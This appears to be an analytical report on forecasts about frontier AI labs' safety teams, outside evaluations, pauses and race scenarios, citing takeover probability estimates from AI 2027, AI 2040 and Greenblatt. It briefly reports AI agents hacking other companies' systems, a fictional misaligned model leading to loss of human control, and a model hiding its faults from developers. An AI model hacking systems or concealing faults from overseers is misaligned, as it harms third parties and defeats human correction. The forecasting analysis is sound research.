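New companies could reach the frontier before they have built a safety team. In November 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Number of New Leading AI Labs* (2024) gave a 60% chance that, before 2030, at least two labs would become leading labs within two years of their founding. By June 2026 this had fallen to about 50%. A company that grows so quickly has little time to hire specialists in dangerous capabilities, even if it intends to.

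FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects slower progress from several new labs. Its median date for a top-five model is October 2031 for Reflection AI, October 2036 for Ineffable Intelligence and June 2039 for AMI Labs. It is very unsure of these dates, and its range for Reflection AI runs from June 2028 to never. A lab could also meet the hundredfold rule well before it had a top-five model. New labs are therefore a reason to doubt that the probability will keep falling into the 2030s, when more of them may have the necessary computing power.

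The forecast is also hard to apply to Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. Its stated purpose is to build safe superintelligence, so it may see no need for a separate safety team. FutureSearch points out that the company deliberately releases no products, so a question based on products or rankings would miss it. Musk's claim that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI describes a similar arrangement, and a judge would have to find out what employees at each company actually do to tell the two apart.

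The same problem can arise at a large lab with many safety researchers. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. OpenAI still has a safety team if the term means any employees whose job is to reduce the risks of the company's models, but the answer is less clear if it means a single department responsible for catastrophic risk. Metaculus recorded the Yes for 2026 before this reorganisation, so the reorganisation can't explain that result, but a similar one in 2029 could decide the next result.

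Metaculus tries to specify in advance which outcomes count, but that is difficult here because the answer depends on how "leading lab" and "safety team" are defined. Metaculus users expected about six "Frontier AI labs", a separately defined group, at the end of 2025, as shown beside Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). Counting six companies rather than three could change the forecast as much as a new law would. Whoever resolves the question must also find out what each company does internally, which is hard because the companies most likely to lack a safety team tend to publish the least.

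Only 41 people had contributed to the forecast by June 2026, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few active users can move the result considerably. Forecasters also have little incentive to update their 2036 forecasts, because they will not learn how well they did for almost ten years. The 2036 forecast was 20% in both September 2025 and June 2026, although the first part of the question had resolved in the meantime and the 2030 forecast had fallen by nine points. Forecasters may have reconsidered and reached the same number, but many may not have returned to the question.

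The June figures also predate the White House Accord, which gives its American signatories a new reason to keep a safety team. The 28% forecast therefore does not account for the events of the following autumn.

### The laxest lab and the effect of competition

The question resolves Yes if even one leading lab has no safety team, whatever the reason, so the answer depends on the laxest lab rather than the typical one. The table shows how the answer could differ from what happens to safety in a race among six leading labs.

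| What happens by January 2030 | Answer | Has competition led a lab to drop safety measures? |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs double their safety staff, and a newcomer has never had any | Yes | No |
| One lab disbands its team because its chief executive thinks the danger is imaginary | Yes | No |
| One lab disbands its team to catch up with rivals that have kept theirs | Yes | Yes |
| All six labs halve their safety staff and testing time because they fear one another | No | Yes |
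| One lab moves its safety staff into product teams, where they continue the same work | Disputed | No |

If all six labs cut back their safety work, that could be the most dangerous outcome, yet it would count as a No. OpenAI's record also seems closer to this outcome, because the best evidence of competitive pressure there is about shorter testing rather than the end of a team.

If forecasters are right, the chance that competition will have left a leading lab without a safety team in January 2030 is below 28%, because their forecast also covers labs that are newcomers or whose leaders do not believe in the danger. If competition accounted for a third of the cases, for instance, the chance would be about 9%, but nobody has measured its share. The 28% does not limit the chance that competition will lead labs to make smaller cuts.

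Polborn's model of restraint implies that the laxest lab still affects the others. A leading lab without a safety team could also give its rivals grounds to use their competitor clauses. A Yes outcome could therefore be an early cause of a race to the bottom, even if the lab lacked a safety team for reasons unrelated to competition.

Other questions would reveal more about competition. The 2023 list included one on how many leading labs would have no safety team in 2030, 2034 and 2045, which would help distinguish a change across the industry from one unusual company. Forecasters could also estimate the chance that a lab with a safety team today will have disbanded it by 2030, first assuming that the leading labs stay within three months of one another, then assuming that one is a year ahead. If they answered 15% for the close race and 5% for the long lead, the difference would suggest how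 much they think competition matters. Other factors could contribute to that difference, because a world in which one lab is a year ahead might also have different laws, fewer leading labs or different beliefs about the danger.

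## Forecasts of related events and scenarios of a race

A leading lab could keep its safety team but shorten its tests or turn away outside evaluators. Metaculus users have estimated the chances of some milder changes like these, and of government action that might prevent them. Others have described how a continued race might unfold and estimated how likely it is to end in disaster.

### Outside testing, cooperation and government checks

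In January 2025, a Metaculus user asked whether any developer would release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation, meaning an outside body's tests for dangerous capabilities (sandman, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). The community prediction rose from 51% earlier in 2026 to 75% in June. The table's June figures are from the page for Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*. The number of forecasters is in brackets where Metaculus showed it.

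| Event | Earlier in 2025 | Late 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation | 51% | 60% (49) | 75% (63) |
| Every frontier lab is collaborating with another on safety research on 1 January 2030 | 16% | 7% (37) | 11% (51) |
| The US government mandates safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 | – | 25% (114) | 34% (167) |
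| The US government gains a formal veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028 | – | 10% (128) | – |
| At least three G7 countries join a new AI safety organisation before 2029 | – | – | 49% (90) |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 | – | – | 5% (110) |

The question on third-party evaluation resolves Yes if developers release even one frontier model without an outside evaluation, so its probability depends partly on how many models they release. If each model has a 7% chance of being released without one, the chance of at least one such release in 2029 is 52% with 10 releases and 77% with 20. Forecasters who came to expect twice as many releases could therefore have raised their estimates by about as much as they did without expecting any lab to become less careful.

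The 75% forecast may also reflect companies that have never used outside evaluators. In October 2025, forecasters on a related question gave Google DeepMind a 20% chance and xAI a 3% chance of having their models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026. If they doubted that these companies met the standard even then, the 2029 question could resolve Yes without any lab dropping a safety measure.

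The 11% forecast on collaboration is low partly because every frontier lab would have to take part. If there were six labs and each independently had a 70% chance of collaborating with another, the chance of all six doing so would be only 12%. Labs do not decide independently, since collaboration takes at least two, but an 11% forecast is still compatible with a lot of cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in 2025.

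Forecasters think the US government is more likely to require safety checks than to gain the power to block a model. Checks are easier to introduce because they could come from an executive order or a regulation as well as a new law. In June 2026, 113 forecasters gave a 44% chance that before 2028 the government would require security clearances for the people leading research on the top models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Forecasters thought this more likely than safety checks, even though it had an earlier deadline. Clearances would help keep secrets from rival countries but would not slow the labs down or make them test more.

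### Pauses and joint limits

In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models before January*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because the lab had detected dangerous capabilities. The answer was No for all three. This is weak evidence of how careful the labs were, because a lab that found no dangerous capability in that period had no reason to pause.

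Metaculus forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Their estimate fell from 2.5% earlier in 2025 to 0.1% by the end of the year (*Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, 2024). Over about the same period, the estimated chance that three or more frontier labs would jointly commit before 2026 to constraining AI capabilities fell from 10% to 0.5% (*Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, 2023). Neither happened by the deadline.

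The forecasters were right, but they deserve little credit for the final figures, which covered only a few weeks. The chance of something happening before a deadline shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the falls do not show that forecasters had lost faith in the labs. A 0.1% chance over twelve weeks is equivalent to about 0.4% a year. If the earlier 2.5% covered half a year, it was equivalent to about 5% a year.

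The events of autumn 2026 would probably have surprised people who held either view. In September, OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after a security failure, and in November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. Neither delay necessarily meets the wording of the pause question, which requires a lab to stop every run above some size. But both are much closer to a pause than one would expect from forecasts of 0.4% or even 5% a year. However, the forecasters could not have known about the break-in at Hugging Face. If they had known in 2025 that OpenAI's agents would soon hack other companies, they would presumably have given a pause a higher chance.

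The case of joint limits is less clear. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, writes that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown, and that Hassabis did so more cautiously. The heads of four frontier labs therefore supported slower progress within days of one another, which few forecasters seem to have expected. But endorsing an essay does not commit a company to anything. The White House Accord, signed two weeks later, jointly committed its signatories to controls and audits but not to any limit on capabilities. If the question had run to the end of November 2026, a strict judge would probably still have answered No.

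The same difficulty arises with a question, closing on 1 January 2027, about whether the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet will publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI. In October 2025, 47 forecasters gave this a 22% chance. OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, but without giving a number. The Accord's signatories agreed that their models should not break into other systems, which is more specific but may count as a rule of conduct rather than a limit on autonomy. Forecasters can therefore predict the labs' behaviour correctly and still lose points because of how a judge interprets one word.

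### Scenarios in which the race continues

Unlike a list of separate probabilities, a scenario can show how one event would lead to another. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company that automates its own research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. When the American company's safety researchers find signs that its best model is misaligned, a committee must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the model and humanity loses control, while in the "slowdown" ending it stops to build a safer one.

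Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, without aiming for a particular ending. They reached the race ending first and added the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so having two endings does not mean that each has a 50% chance. They considered 2027, the story's date for AGI, the single most likely year, but thought AGI would probably arrive later.

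In July 2026, the same group published AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. It calls this Plan A and compares it with four alternatives:

- sabotaging China's AI projects (Plan B);
- using some of America's lead for safety work (Plan C);
- racing at full speed (Plan D); and
- halting indefinitely (Plan S).

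The group does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down on its own. The Japanese website Timewell reports that the group gives Plan D a 25% to 50% chance, which makes it the most likely path, and Plan A 3% to 15%. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the range for Plan A or something like it is 5% to 20%, which may be higher because it includes looser versions of the deal. Both ranges are compatible with the 5% chance that Metaculus users gave to a treaty before 2030, since a deal could also come later.

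All of these figures are the authors' judgements about which path governments and companies will take. Estimates of how dangerous a path would be are different, because they assume that the path has already been chosen.

| Estimate | Who made it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover | AI Futures Project, summer 2026 | An 18-month takeoff at full speed |
| About 40% chance of irreversible AI takeover | AI Futures Project, summer 2026 | Assessors limit each US company's risk, and the US stays ahead of China |
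| More than 50% chance of losing control | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Current race conditions continue |
| About 15% chance of total catastrophe | Kokotajlo, July 2026 | The US and China carry out Plan A |
| 7% chance of AI takeover | Greenblatt, October 2025 | Very strong political will to reduce the risk |
| 75% chance of AI takeover | Greenblatt, October 2025 | Almost no dedicated effort to reduce the risk |

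The estimates of 75% and 40% come from the worked example that Gan used to calibrate his model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents the numbers as very uncertain and chosen "for the sake of example". It proposes that independent assessors with access to each company's internal systems estimate that company's risk, and that the government require every company to stay below a limit. A company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that its plans keep the risk low enough.

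The example has three companies, each limited to an average risk of about 1% a month. Over 18 months, that adds up to a 42% chance that at least one of them causes a takeover. A full-speed race with a total risk of 75% would mean about 2.5% a month at each company, so the limit cuts the monthly risk by more than half but still leaves a very large total. A slower takeoff would require a stricter limit. Over 30 months, a 1% limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6%.

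Much of the remaining risk comes from competition with China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a slowdown in the United States alone could not last much longer than that. Lifland wrote in December that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement. The 40% applies to the group's policy of using safety cases to slow AI development. By December, however, the group thought this was not the right approach for the time being and preferred limits on the computing power that companies use for research.

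Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of takeover under five plans, which differ in political will rather than speed. These are not the lettered plans in *AI 2040*, which he helped write. In his Plan D, a small team inside the company works to reduce the risk with limited computing power, and in Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He puts the risk of takeover at 75% in Plan E, the closest of the five to a leading lab with no safety team.

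The two estimates of 75% come from people who work together and they rest on different assumptions, so they don't confirm each other. No takeoff has happened yet, so nobody can check such numbers against past cases. They are more useful for comparing policies under one person's assumptions. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would put every figure in the table much lower but might still agree that a full-speed race is the most dangerous option.

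Kokotajlo expects a race to end badly because he thinks developers would need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run, which would take more than a few months. He thinks this would be necessary because a capable model could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. If he is right, a lab could keep its whole safety team and still fail because it never gave the team time to act on what it found.

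Expert surveys give little information about how much of the risk comes from competition. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with existential risk gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The survey had no question about how much of this danger came from competition, though one respondent volunteered that competition between companies and countries would lead to superintelligence that people could not control. People who think the risk is small are unlikely to work in this field, so the median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

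### Forecasters' errors about the speed of AI

Forecasts about a race depend on how fast AI will improve, which most forecasters have underestimated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

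| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
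| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

These four failures are related because better models raise both test scores and revenue. Anyone who misjudged the general trend was therefore likely to miss on several measures at once. Todd made the same mistake and says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last. He says he had corrected this by the end of the year and forecast more accurately afterward, so forecasts from June 2026 may be less biased than older ones.

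*AI 2027* did comparatively well, although it overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised their estimate to about 75% in July. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. Even this scenario underestimated revenue, however. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

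Forecasters who misjudge technology may still predict well how labs and governments will behave, since institutions often change more slowly. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

Faster progress does change what the forecasts mean, though, because a model that a lab releases without outside evaluation in 2029 may be far more capable than forecasters had in mind. Faster progress could also raise or lower the probabilities. Labs that improve their models faster may release more of them and have less time to test each one. But Amodei gave the acceleration of AI as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and a government alarmed by rapid progress might require checks sooner.

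### Whether the forecasts fit together

Between 2025 and June 2026, forecasters raised their probability of an unevaluated release in 2029 to 75% and lowered their probability of a leading lab without a safety team in 2030 to 28%. These changes are compatible. If both June forecasts are right, there is at least a 47% chance (75 minus 28) that an unevaluated release happens in 2029 and every leading lab has a safety team in 2030. The same subtraction gives a minimum of only 23% for the autumn 2025 forecasts and 11% for those from earlier that year.

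The forecasts, taken at face value, suggest that forecasters increasingly expect labs to keep their safety teams but release some models without running every safety check. This fits OpenAI's record and the theoretical models of a race, in which a lab gains most by cutting the work that delays a release.

The calculation assumes that the two questions cover the same companies, but they may not. The safety-team question defines a leading lab broadly. A different definition of a frontier model could bring in developers that are not leading labs, or leave out some that are. The two questions also had different forecasters, with 63 people having answered the one on evaluations by June and 41 the one on safety teams. At least 14 of the 63 had joined since October, and if they were more pessimistic than the others, the forecast could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

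A lab that releases a model without outside evaluation is not necessarily doing less safety work. It might test the model thoroughly itself and keep outsiders away to protect its secrets, or decide that a small update to a model outsiders had already examined did not need another evaluation. Forecasters who expect many such updates could give Yes a very high probability while expecting the most important models to be tested more than they are now.

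The forecast of mandatory US checks also allows for this. Forecasters put the chance of such checks at 34%, which leaves a 66% chance that the government will not introduce them in time. Since 75% is more than 66%, forecasters must think that a developer could release an unevaluated model even if the checks became mandatory. For instance, the rules might allow companies to test their own models, or the model might come from a developer outside the United States.

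The White House Accord, which came after the June forecasts, calls for both an internal team and an outside auditor. But an auditor can review a company's controls without testing each model for dangerous capabilities, so a signatory could keep its promise and still release an unevaluated model. DeepSeek and other developers that did not sign could also release one. The Accord therefore gives forecasters more reason to lower the probability that an American lab will have no safety team than the probability of an unevaluated release.
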